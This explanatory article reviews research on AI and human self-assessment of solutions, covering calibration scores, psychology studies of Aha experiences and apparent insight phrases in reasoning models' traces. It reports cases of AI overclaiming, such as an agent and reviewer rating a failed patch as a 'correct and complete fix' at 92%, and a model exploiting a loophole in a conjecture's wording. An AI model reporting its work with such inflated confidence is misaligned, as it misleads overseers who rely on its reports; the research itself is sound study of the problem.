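# Does a language model know when it has solved a problem?

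## What it means to claim a solution, and how such claims are scored

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write text in reply to requests. People give them equations, broken software and open mathematical conjectures, and the reply often presents the problem as solved. Such a reply is a claimed solution, whether or not it is right. When checking is slow or expensive, a user may for some time have only the confidence expressed with the claim to judge it by, so it matters how closely that confidence tracks success.

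*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An engineer wants an AI system to fix an error in an authentication service. Before it writes any code, she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%. Partway through, the estimate is 78%. When the patch is ready, a reviewing system rates it at 92% and calls it a "correct and complete fix". She then tries a reviewer told to look for bugs, which still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

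This case alone proves little. A model that is right on 92% of the claims it rates at 92% is still wrong on 8% of them, and this could be one of those errors. To distinguish bad luck from overconfidence, researchers need many attempts, a rule for what counts as success, and a way to score the model's stated confidence against the outcomes.

Much of the evidence concerns reasoning models and agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model as one that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Those written steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. The system that wrote the failed patch was an agent.

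### Four kinds of self-assessment

A forecast is the confidence a model states before it attempts a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls this in-advance confidence, to distinguish it from the after-the-fact confidence a model states once it has an answer. A forecast helps a user decide whether an attempt is worth making. Forecasts on short tasks can be hard to obtain from a reasoning model, because it can work through the entire task in its hidden trace before it gives a number. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the models' allowance of reasoning text to zero for single-step tasks.

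After a model has tried a problem, its claim to have solved it is the solution it offers, usually without a probability. Bengio and colleagues give an example in passing, a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning trace answers "sugar cube" and adds that the answer fits the riddle nicely. The correct answer is a coffee bean. Researchers can't compute a calibration score from the model's remark, but they can count how many such claims are right or go back and ask the model for a probability.

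That probability, given on request, is the model's stated confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this explicit elicitation, and it covers phrases such as "I'm not sure" as well as percentages. A researcher can ask at any stage, so a stated confidence may express a forecast, a view of work in progress or a verdict on a finished solution. Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity for an agent as

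$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid I)$$

where IS stands for "I succeed" and $I$ is whatever information is available at that moment: the task description alone, a partial record of the work, or the finished patch. The number is still a piece of generated text. It may partly reflect how the question was worded, or the model's training to follow instructions, a limitation that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, acknowledge for their own measurements.

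An internal signal of whether an answer is right may not appear in the model's text. A language model produces words by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and researchers can read those probabilities directly. In one method, researchers ask the model whether an answer it has just given is true, then measure the probability it assigns to "true" as against "false". In another, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Both methods need access that companies often do not give to outsiders.

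These four can disagree. A single attempt could come with a forecast of 40%, an unqualified announcement of success, a stated confidence of 90% and a probe reading of 20%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes the uncertainty a model expresses in words from its internal uncertainty, and argues that the first should match the second. Even if they matched perfectly, the answer could still be wrong, because the internal state can favour a wrong answer. People can also have an Aha experience, a sudden and pleasant feeling of certainty that can accompany a solution. For models, "sense of having solved" means only what a model states or what its internal activity encodes, with no assumption about feeling.

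### What counts as solved

In research, it is easy to state a confidence of 0.9 without specifying exactly what is 90% likely to be true. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, met this difficulty when they ran a mathematics agent on problems from a public database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Their account of what went wrong shows three distinct ways a claimed solution can fail.

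The argument may simply be wrong: a step does not follow, a calculation slips, or a case is missing.

An argument may also be sound but answer a different question. Statement fidelity is whether the statement proved is the one that was asked about. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, describe a conjecture that they had written down without excluding $a=0$. At that value the equation imposed no real condition, and the model's answer exploited the gap. The answer was correct for the question as written but did not solve the intended problem. For one Erdős problem, the agent of Feng and colleagues correctly solved a nontrivial question that the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's own wording was flawed. More often, the agent picked a legitimate but unintended reading of a technical term because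 nobody had told it the database's conventions.

Finally, the result may be correct and answer the intended question, but already be known. Feng and colleagues report that their agent found a counterexample to an Erdős problem that turned out to be a variant of a 2012 Chinese competition question. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled another Erdős problem, apparently without its authors noticing. Lack of novelty counts as a failure only when the claim is one of discovery, since a bug fix doesn't need to be original. In claims of discovery, it also raises a question of credit, because a model may reproduce something from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

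A formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, protects against a wrong argument and leaves the other two failures open.

Every score compares a stated confidence with a verdict of success or failure, so it depends on how someone decides the verdict. If a model gives 0.9 to a proof that is valid for a misprinted problem, its confidence is reasonable as a judgement that the proof is valid, but wrong as a judgement that the intended problem is solved. Khaitan and colleagues dropped such questions from their main analysis, along with problems that already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. Another team could defensibly have counted the same answers as failures, or even as successes, which would have changed the scores without any change in the model's output.

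### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Suppose a model makes $N$ attempts. For attempt $i$ it states a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The base rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds it:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i, \qquad \text{overconfidence} = \bar{p} - \bar{y}, \quad \text{with } \bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$$

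A negative difference means underconfidence. The base rate depends on both the model and the set of problems. A model that always states a confidence of 0.9 is not overconfident on a set where it solves 90% of the problems, but is very overconfident on a set where it solves 10%, even though its behaviour is the same.

Calibration asks for more than agreement on average. In the definition that Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use, a model that assigns a probability of 80% should be right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the attempts into bands by stated confidence, take the gap in each band between mean confidence and success rate, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands:

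$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of attempts in band $b$, and a perfect ECE is zero. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which is why Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence. ECE also depends on where the bands fall, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten equal bands, Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for a stated confidence of exactly 1, and Khaitan and colleagues use five between 0.5 and 1.

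The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Squaring makes a confident error expensive: a failure at 0.9 costs 0.81, and a failure at 0.3 costs 0.09. The score also rewards honesty, in a precise sense. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected cost is

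$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Two reference points help in reading it. Stating 0.5 on everything always gives 0.25, and stating the base rate on everything gives $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. A model that scores worse than the second figure would have done better to repeat its own average success rate every time.

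Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The standard measure has an unwieldy name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, and a simple meaning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper of that title, puts it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $S$ successes and $F$ failures there are $S \times F$ such pairs. If the success has the higher confidence in $W$ of them, and the two are level in $T$, then

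$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{W + T/2}{S \times F}$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success outranks every failure. The half-credit for ties follows the convention of Khaitan and colleagues, and it matters whenever a model gives the same number to many problems. AUROC becomes unstable when there are few successes. With only three, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers AUROC by a third.

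AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model that raises all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. A model can therefore have a good AUROC even if its probabilities are absurd. It can also have perfect calibration but no discrimination. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

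### Three models that solve three problems in ten

In an invented example for comparing the scores, models A, B and C each attempt ten problems and present all ten as solved. Each is right on three, so the base rate is 0.3. The models differ only in the confidence they state. The ECE column uses ten equal bands.

| Model | Confidence on its 3 successes | Confidence on its 7 failures | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
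|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 1 |

Model A's squared errors are 0.01 on three problems and 0.81 on seven. They add up to 5.7, so its Brier score, the mean over the ten problems, is 0.57. Model C's squared errors are 0.04 on three problems and 0.01 on seven, which add up to 0.19 and give a Brier score of 0.019. Pairing each success with each failure gives 21 pairs. A and B assign the same confidence to both problems in every pair, so each has an AUROC of 0.5. C assigns higher confidence to the success in all 21 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

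On ECE, B beats C. Model C is slightly too doubtful about its successes and slightly too sure of its failures, and B, which gives every problem the same number, has no error of this kind to count. C also shows how much the bands matter: put all ten of its attempts into a single band and its ECE falls from 0.13 to 0.01, because the two errors nearly cancel. The Brier score ranks the models more sensibly, since it responds to calibration and discrimination together. If $p_k$ is each distinct confidence a model states, $n_k$ the number of attempts that receive it and $\bar{y}_k$ their success rate, the score splits exactly into three parts:

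$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The first part is the penalty for miscalibration, the second is the credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, and the third depends only on the base rate. The sum is 0.36 − 0 + 0.21 for A, 0 − 0 + 0.21 for B, and 0.019 − 0.21 + 0.21 for C. Lowering all of A's numbers from 0.9 to 0.3 turns A into B and removes the whole calibration penalty. Applying the same adjustment to all of B's numbers can't turn B into C, because B gives the same number to the problems it solved and the ones it didn't.

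Suppose an overseer, a person or a program, must decide which of the ten claims to accept and has time to check only three. An overseer who trusts Model A's numbers will accept all ten claims, and seven of them are wrong. Model B's numbers correctly indicate that about three in ten claims are right, but they don't help the overseer choose which to check, so three checks will find 0.9 correct solutions on average. With Model C, the overseer checks the three claims at 0.8 and finds all three correct. The same difference appears if the models may abstain, that is, say that they have no solution. B can avoid wrong claims only by also withholding its three right ones, a trade-off that Yona and colleagues expect wherever discrimination is weak. C can abstain on the seven problems it got wrong and still submit its three correct solutions.

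Discrimination alone would not be enough for this overseer either. Suppose C had stated 0.95 on its successes and 0.85 on its failures. Its AUROC would still be 1, but its Brier score would rise to about 0.51, and anyone who took the stated probabilities at face value would accept all ten claims, as with A. An overseer with a record of how earlier claims turned out could learn to set the threshold at 0.9, but on a new kind of problem, with no such record, the overseer could not know where to set it.

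## When the human Aha feeling is right and when it misleads

People, too, often have to judge their own ideas with no record of how earlier ones turned out. An answer can feel right immediately but take months to check. The mathematician Yitang Zhang said of the moment when he saw how to prove a theorem about prime numbers, "I immediately realized that it would work", and he was right. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022) recounts the story and adds that the proof then took him months. Psychologists have tried since the 1980s to find out how often people with that feeling are right, and they have recently learned to produce it for wrong answers.

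Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, told their participants that in an Aha moment the solution suddenly dawns on you, everything is clear at once, and you are fairly confident without checking. An answer that came in steps and still seemed to need a check did not count. If researchers tell people that an Aha includes confidence, they partly create any correlation they find between the two. Writers on AI have since used "Aha moment" for changes of direction in models' reasoning traces, but the experiments on the feeling itself were all done with people.

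### How much the feeling tells

In the earliest measurements, the psychologist Janet Metcalfe asked people at regular intervals how "warm" they felt, meaning how close they thought they were to a solution. In 1987 she and Wiebe compared multi-step problems, such as moving a stack of discs between pegs, with insight puzzles, which usually require seeing the problem in a new way. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) summarises the result. Warmth climbed gradually before a correct answer on the multi-step problems but hardly rose on the insight puzzles until the answer came. People therefore could not forecast their own success on the insight puzzles.

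Metcalfe's 1986 study bears more directly on whether suddenness is a good sign. Danek and Wiley report that 76% of the correct solutions in it followed a sudden jump from flat warmth ratings, but so did 52% of the wrong ones. For a person who is right half the time, a jump would therefore raise the chance that an answer is right only from 50% to about 59%. Metcalfe asked only about warmth, not about Aha experiences. Hedne and colleagues collected warmth ratings on magic tricks and found no difference between solutions that came with an Aha and solutions that did not. Their test was weak because it used three or four ratings per problem, where the 1987 study allowed up to forty, and it left out 70% of the trials.

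Most later researchers ask people, after each answer, whether it came as an insight or through step-by-step analysis. They usually use compound remote associates problems, in which three words, such as *board*, *magic* and *death*, each combine with the same fourth word, here *black*. People can solve these either way, so researchers can compare the two routes on a single kind of problem. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave 459 students thirty of these problems, with thirty seconds for each. Answers that students reported as insights were right 63% of the time, compared with 38% for answers they said they had worked out.

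Some accuracy figures are much higher. *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) puts the accuracy of insight answers at 92%, using data from a 2016 study by Salvi and colleagues. Salvi's participants solved remote associates, anagrams, visually degraded images and rebuses (puzzles that hide a phrase in the layout of words). Insight answers were more accurate than other answers on all four.

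Hedne and colleagues asked 51 students to explain magic tricks, and explanations that came with an Aha were correct more often than the others, by 20 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately left confidence out of their definition of an Aha. Zedelius and Schooler (2015), in *Mind wandering “Ahas” versus mindful reasoning*, found a wider gap among 70 people recruited online.

| Study | Task | Right when people reported insight | Right when they did not |
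|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | Fourth word that fits three others | 63% | 38% |
| Ellis and colleagues | What three clues have in common | 38% | 19% |
| Ellis and colleagues | Campus place from three clues | 63% | 34% |
| Zedelius and Schooler | Fourth word that fits three others | 63% | 25% |
| Hedne and colleagues | How a magic trick works | 57% | 37% |

In every row, answers that came with an Aha feeling were better than answers that didn't, but how often they were right depended on the task. Insights about what three clues have in common were right 38% of the time, no more often than laboriously reasoned answers on the fourth-word task. A student who had learned how far to trust an insight from the fourth-word task would have been badly overconfident on the three-clue task.

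When people sort their own answers by whether they felt an insight, the sorting may also reflect how hard each puzzle was. Across the thirty puzzles that Zedelius and Schooler used, a puzzle's average insight rating correlated at 0.85 with the share of people who solved it. An easy puzzle may produce both a quick correct answer and a report of insight. Participants also rated every puzzle, including those on which they ran out of time, so some of the failures behind the 25% were blank answers.

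In a second study, Zedelius and Schooler therefore told participants which approach to use. For one block of puzzles, participants were to let the answer "pop" into mind, and for another, to list associations systematically, word by word. Accuracy was 50% under both instructions. A control group without instructions scored 53%, but the difference was not reliable. Participants nevertheless rated the insight approach as more effective, at 5.05 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale.

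This null result is good evidence against the advice to sit back and wait for inspiration, and it undermines the step from "insights are usually right" to "insight is a better way of thinking". It is much weaker evidence against the feeling as a sign of a correct answer, because the analysis compares instructions rather than Aha reports, and someone listing associations as instructed can still have the answer pop up. The feeling could still indicate that an answer is correct even if trying to bring it on doesn't help people solve more problems.

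### Why the feeling might track the truth

Laukkonen and colleagues (2023) propose that people use the Aha feeling as a shortcut for choosing among ideas, which they call the Eureka heuristic. They argue that much of the work behind an insight happens outside awareness. For example, people can solve a problem thanks to a hint they never noticed. When the idea surfaces, they can't inspect the steps that led to it, as they could after deliberate analysis, but they still have to decide whether to pursue it. In this account, the feeling guides that decision. It is stronger when the idea fits better with what the person already knows and with the present situation, and a strong feeling lets the person act on the idea before checking it.

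In support, they cite their own experiment, in which participants squeezed a grip-measuring device when they had an Aha moment. The harder participants squeezed, the more likely their answer was to be right. The theory also has a more speculative neural version, in which the pleasure and certainty come from the weight that the brain, through dopamine, gives to a surprising new idea.

Proponents of the heuristic accept that it can mislead, because an idea can fit what a person knows without being true. If the person's knowledge is sound, ideas that fit it will usually be true. But if the knowledge is false, or if recent events have brought the wrong part of it to mind, the same process should make the person just as certain of a wrong answer.

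Another account starts from time. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, describe the proposal that an Aha is a metacognitive prediction error, meaning an error in a prediction about one's own thinking. On seeing a problem, a solver forms a rough expectation of how long it will take. The Aha depends on

$$\text{prediction error} = \text{expected solving time} - \text{actual solving time}$$

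and occurs when this is positive. Someone who expected to need ten minutes and has an answer after one should feel a strong Aha; someone who expected one minute and took one should feel little. The proposal treats the pleasure as an internal reward for doing better than predicted.

Moroshkina and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving rebus puzzles to 160 Russian speakers. Participants rated each puzzle's difficulty within five seconds of seeing it, and again after they had solved it or seen the answer. The difficulty rating fell more when the Aha was stronger. Puzzles that looked hard at first generally took longer to solve, but this link was weaker when the Aha was strong, as we would expect if an Aha marks cases where the first estimate was wrong. However, the data are correlational, and participants gave the second rating after they knew whether they had solved the puzzle, so a pleasant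 success could have made it look easier in hindsight.

The equation has no term for whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer that arrives early gives the same positive error as a right one. On this account, the feeling tracks truth only as far as early answers tend to be correct. Correct solutions did come sooner in Danek and Wiley's experiment, taking 36 seconds on average compared with 42 for wrong ones, but a difference that small is weak grounds for feeling certain. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an idea that fits what a person knows will often also come quickly. Both allow for false insights, but neither predicts how common they should be.

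### Wrong answers that feel right

Danek and Wiley looked for false insights, which should not exist if insight consists in seeing a problem's true structure, as the Gestalt psychologists who began the study of insight held. They showed 70 students short films of a professional magician and asked how each trick worked. Students gave a solution and rated their Aha from 0 to 100, without receiving feedback. The instructions encouraged them to offer any plausible idea, even if they were unsure of it, which led to many errors. Of 1,778 solutions to 35 tricks, 654 were correct.

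Correct solutions had a mean Aha rating of 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, so the feeling was informative again. But 417 of the wrong solutions, or 37%, scored above the mean for correct ones. Even if all 654 correct solutions had also scored above that mean, which is hardly possible, wrong solutions would have accounted for 417 of the 1,071 strong Aha experiences. At least 39% of the strong experiences therefore accompanied errors, because wrong solutions were so common.

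Pleasure, suddenness and certainty, the main components of the Aha experience, predicted the Aha rating for both correct and wrong solutions. Relief helped to predict the rating only when the solution was correct, and surprise only when it was wrong. Both effects were small, and it is hard to see how a solver could use them to tell a true insight from a false one.

A tougher test is whether people can tell their correct Ahas from their incorrect ones. Hedne and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each participant, using only the confidence ratings for solutions that came with an Aha. The average was 0.57, which they could not distinguish from chance (0.5). For solutions without an Aha, the average was 0.64, clearly above chance.

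People probably retain some ability to tell their good insights from their bad ones, though it seems modest. Hedne and colleagues lean towards concluding that an Aha blunts people's judgement of their own answers, but the evidence falls short of that. The difference between the two averages was not significant, and only about thirty participants contributed to it. When the researchers pooled all the insight solutions instead of scoring each person separately, confidence was higher for the correct ones, at 81 against 74 out of 100.

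People are also less likely to give up a wrong solution if it came with an Aha. After each trick, Hedne and colleagues offered four possible explanations, one of them correct, and asked people how they had chosen. When people's original solution had been wrong, they chose the option most like it 63% of the time if they had felt an Aha and 51% of the time if they hadn't. When the original solution had been correct, the Aha made no difference to how often they chose the most similar option.

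Grimmer and colleagues set out to cause false insights, which had arisen by accident in both magic studies. In each of six rounds, 150 students studied a list of ten related words, such as *flowerpot*, *shovel* and *seedling*, which bring *gardener* to mind without including it. The students then solved four anagrams. One was a lure, which contained the letters of a word unrelated to the list, such as *endanger*, in an order that looked as if it spelled *gardener*. To get the resemblance right, the researchers compared images of the scrambled and intended words pixel by pixel. The other three were anagrams of a word from the list, a related word not on the list, and an unrelated word. After typing each answer, students said whether they had had an Aha experience and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 10.

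Students had false insights on 37% of the lures, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams. Part of this gap exists because the lures were harder, so there were more wrong answers that could come with an Aha. Students solved only about 15% of the lures, compared with roughly 45% to 67% of the other anagrams. By a rough estimate from the published averages, about 44% of failures on the lures came with an Aha, compared with roughly 15% to 27% of failures on the other anagrams. The lures therefore seem to have made wrong answers more convincing as well as more frequent.

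A further experiment, with 150 people online, tested the related word list and the misleading appearance separately and together. With both, people had false insights on 24% of lures. The figure was 12% with the list alone, 7% with the appearance alone, and 9% with neither. The rate rose reliably only when the list had already put an idea in the person's mind and the problem looked as though that idea solved it.

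Grimmer and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that the students had spotted the pattern and were deliberately guessing words related to the list. They think this unlikely because an answer reached by such reasoning would not have felt like an Aha.

The false insights did feel weaker. Students rated them 5.81 out of 10 on average, against 6.12 for true ones, and in the online experiment the averages were 5.43 and 6.06. So a weaker feeling is some sign that an insight may be false. But someone having a single Aha experience has nothing to compare it with, and presumably can't detect the difference of a third of a point that a researcher can find in hundreds of ratings.

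### Certainty that attaches to the wrong idea

A false insight is a wrong answer that feels right to the person who came up with it. Insight misattribution happens when someone solves one problem, correctly or not, and the resulting certainty carries over to something else.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with 300 participants in *The dark side of Eureka*. Participants saw statements with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". They tried to unscramble the word, then rated how true the statement was. Unscrambling *lithium* provides no evidence about the weights of metals, yet people rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was largest when they also reported an Aha, with a standardised difference (*d*) of 0.63, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread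 of the scores. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Facts about metals are easy to look up, and few people have much at stake in them. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) instead tested claims that nobody can settle, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion" or "It is useless to pursue justice". They recruited two samples of 1,500 Americans, using the second as a replication. People in one group saw each claim with its last word scrambled and had fifteen seconds to unscramble it. They then saw the full claim, rated its truth from 1 to 12, and said whether they had had an Aha. The other group only read and rated the complete claims.

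In the first sample, people rated claims an average of 7.21 on a twelve-point scale when the anagram had brought an Aha and 6.35 when it had not. In the second, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. The standardised effects were 0.23 and 0.25, well under half the size of the 2020 figure. A shift of less than one point is too small to change anyone's mind, and people gave their ratings within seconds of the anagram, so the ratings don't measure lasting belief. The replication makes it unlikely, though, that the shift was a fluke.

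The comparison between the two groups is less secure. People who had anagrams rated the claims higher overall than people who did not, averaging 6.62 versus 5.75 in the first sample. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who reported an Aha on none or all of them, and these rules could remove people only from the anagram group. The analysis included 443 people with anagrams and 807 without in the first sample, and 434 and 805 in the second. Those who remained in the anagram group may have differed from the other group in patience, ability or willingness to agree, and any of these differences could have changed their average rating.

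Comparing each person's Aha trials with the same person's other trials avoids that problem, but the researchers still could not assign Aha experiences at random. People also reported them after rating the claim, so someone who found a claim convincing might have been readier to say "Aha". Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this order, but reply that people reported Aha experiences about as often for the most believable claims as for the least believable ones, which they would not expect if believing a claim led people to report an Aha.

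The next experiment, with 1,564 recruits, partly addressed both worries. Hints made the anagrams comparable in difficulty, and every group had to solve anagrams at some point, so the groups lost people at similar rates. More importantly, one group waited ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the claim. Without the delay, people again rated claims higher when they had an Aha, averaging 7.54 against 6.60, an effect of 0.23. With the delay, the averages were 6.20 and 6.02, and the effect of 0.03 was indistinguishable from zero. If people had been reporting an Aha because they liked the claim, the delay should not have mattered so much.

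When the researchers looked only at anagrams that people had solved correctly, the effect was 0.16 without a delay and 0.06 with one, and the difference between the conditions was no longer significant. People in the delay condition also solved the scrambled word on its own, whereas without the delay it appeared inside the unfinished claim. The effect may therefore have disappeared because of the ten seconds, the separation of word and claim, or both. The paper also reports 676 people in the analysis, but its group sizes add up to 559. The finding that the error requires a person to encounter the claim and the Aha together is plausible and reasonably well supported. The idea that ten seconds is enough to remove the error needs another test.

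### Four conditions under which the feeling misleads

These experiments and two studies from 2026 identify four situations in which an Aha is a poor guide: when the person's prior knowledge is misleading, when something else triggers the feeling at the same moment, when the answer came easily, and when the problem has no clear right answer.

**Misleading prior knowledge.** Grimmer and colleagues needed only a ten-word list to point people towards a wrong answer. Outside the laboratory, the misleading knowledge may be a belief that someone has held for years. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the mathematician John Nash, who believed during his illness that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Asked why he believed this, Nash answered that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a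 false idea can feel like a correct one. Rechecking the idea in one's head will not help much, because that relies on the same knowledge that made it feel right, so the check has to use something from outside.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that their result with scrambled words in statements about free will has a parallel in conspiracy theories such as QAnon. When followers work out vague clues for themselves, the satisfaction of solving them may make the larger story feel true. This is speculation, though it fits their data. A pause may be of limited use in such cases, because the delay in the experiment separated a claim from an unrelated Aha. Nobody in these studies tested whether waiting weakens the conviction when the wrong idea itself causes the Aha.

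In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) argue that people infer an Aha from cues, much as they infer how well they have understood a text, rather than observing it directly in their own thought processes. They argue that two of the most likely cues are fluency, the feeling that thinking is quick and easy, and the pleasure of having an answer. If they are right, an Aha rating can be wrong, like any other judgement.

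Their experiment tested this idea against the traditional view that the strongest Aha comes when someone starts on the wrong track and then suddenly sees the problem differently. They gave 377 students four puzzles about moving matchsticks or coins, asked for the first move that came to mind, and then allowed three minutes for a solution. After each solution, students rated from 1 to 5 how much it had felt like an Aha moment. Contrary to the traditional view, ratings were highest when the first move was right. On the two matchstick arithmetic puzzles, correct solutions that followed a wrong start felt no more like an Aha than wrong solutions did.

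Correct solutions still had higher ratings than wrong ones on all four puzzles, by 0.4 to 1.35 points, so fluency is a somewhat useful cue. It misleads when an answer comes easily for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, such as familiarity or a recent reminder. Wiley and Miller concede that some students may have rethought the puzzle before reporting a first move, so solutions that seemed effortless may not have been. They also inferred the role of fluency from the pattern of ratings rather than manipulating fluency directly.

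The result also fits poorly with the prediction-error account. A student who sees the right move at once may never have expected the puzzle to be hard, so there would be little prediction error to cause pleasure. The account could still fit the result if the students expected all the puzzles to be difficult, but Wiley and Miller did not ask them.

A plot for a screenplay has no clear right answer, unlike an anagram, whose solution a person can recognise from their stored knowledge of words. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, suspected that the Aha feeling would be less reliable for problems without a definite answer. They reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks, noted whether it had come with an Aha, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. The writers and physicists rated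 the same ideas again six months later.

| Ideas | Rating at the time | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an Aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without an Aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an Aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an Aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' Aha ideas lost value. McGuinness and colleagues call the initial excess the "Aha glow" and attribute it to the open-ended nature of writing, but writers and physicists differ in many other ways, and physicists have open-ended problems too. The highest ratings fell while all the lower ones rose, and some movement of that kind is expected whenever people rate the same things twice, because an unusually high first rating is partly luck. The physicists' Aha ideas gained no more than their other ideas did, so the table does not show that an Aha in physics is a sign of hidden merit. At both dates, people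 rated only their own ideas.

McGuinness and colleagues met most of these objections in a laboratory study where the same 100 people did both kinds of task. They attempted thirty fourth-word puzzles and thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each response, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. On the word puzzles, this rating had an average correlation of 0.59 with whether the answer was right. On the unusual uses, its correlation with the creativity scores of two independent judges was 0.16. Judges' opinions are a noisier standard than a list of correct answers, but their averaged scores were fairly reliable, and noise alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

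Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people's insight ratings carried some information about the quality of their open-ended ideas. When a person's insight rating for an idea was one point higher, the judges' creativity score was 0.08 higher on average. The person's own creativity rating, also on a scale that ran up to 5, was 0.27 higher, more than three times the increase in the judges' score.

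## Apparent moments of insight in models' written reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes write passages that read like a person having an Aha experience. The best-known example comes from R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek announced in January 2025. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and restarted the derivation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) presents this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work without instruction. The published excerpt ends before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the new derivation was better than the old one.

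DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model attempted maths, coding and logic problems, a program checked each final answer, and training made the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. The only other reward was for correct formatting. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" came to appear five to seven times as often, and the use of "wait" rose sharply after step 8,000 of 10,400. That rise may be due to longer responses, which gave the word more text to appear in. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and responses became much longer.

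### Where the words came from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, doubted that reinforcement learning had produced the behaviour. They tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. It already wrote "wait" and "Aha!" in some of its answers. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, so training had probably amplified an existing habit. The habit also seems to grow gradually. In *Logic-RL* (2025), words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common over 1,800 training steps, and *SRPO* (2025) reports a similar rise in reflection and backtracking.

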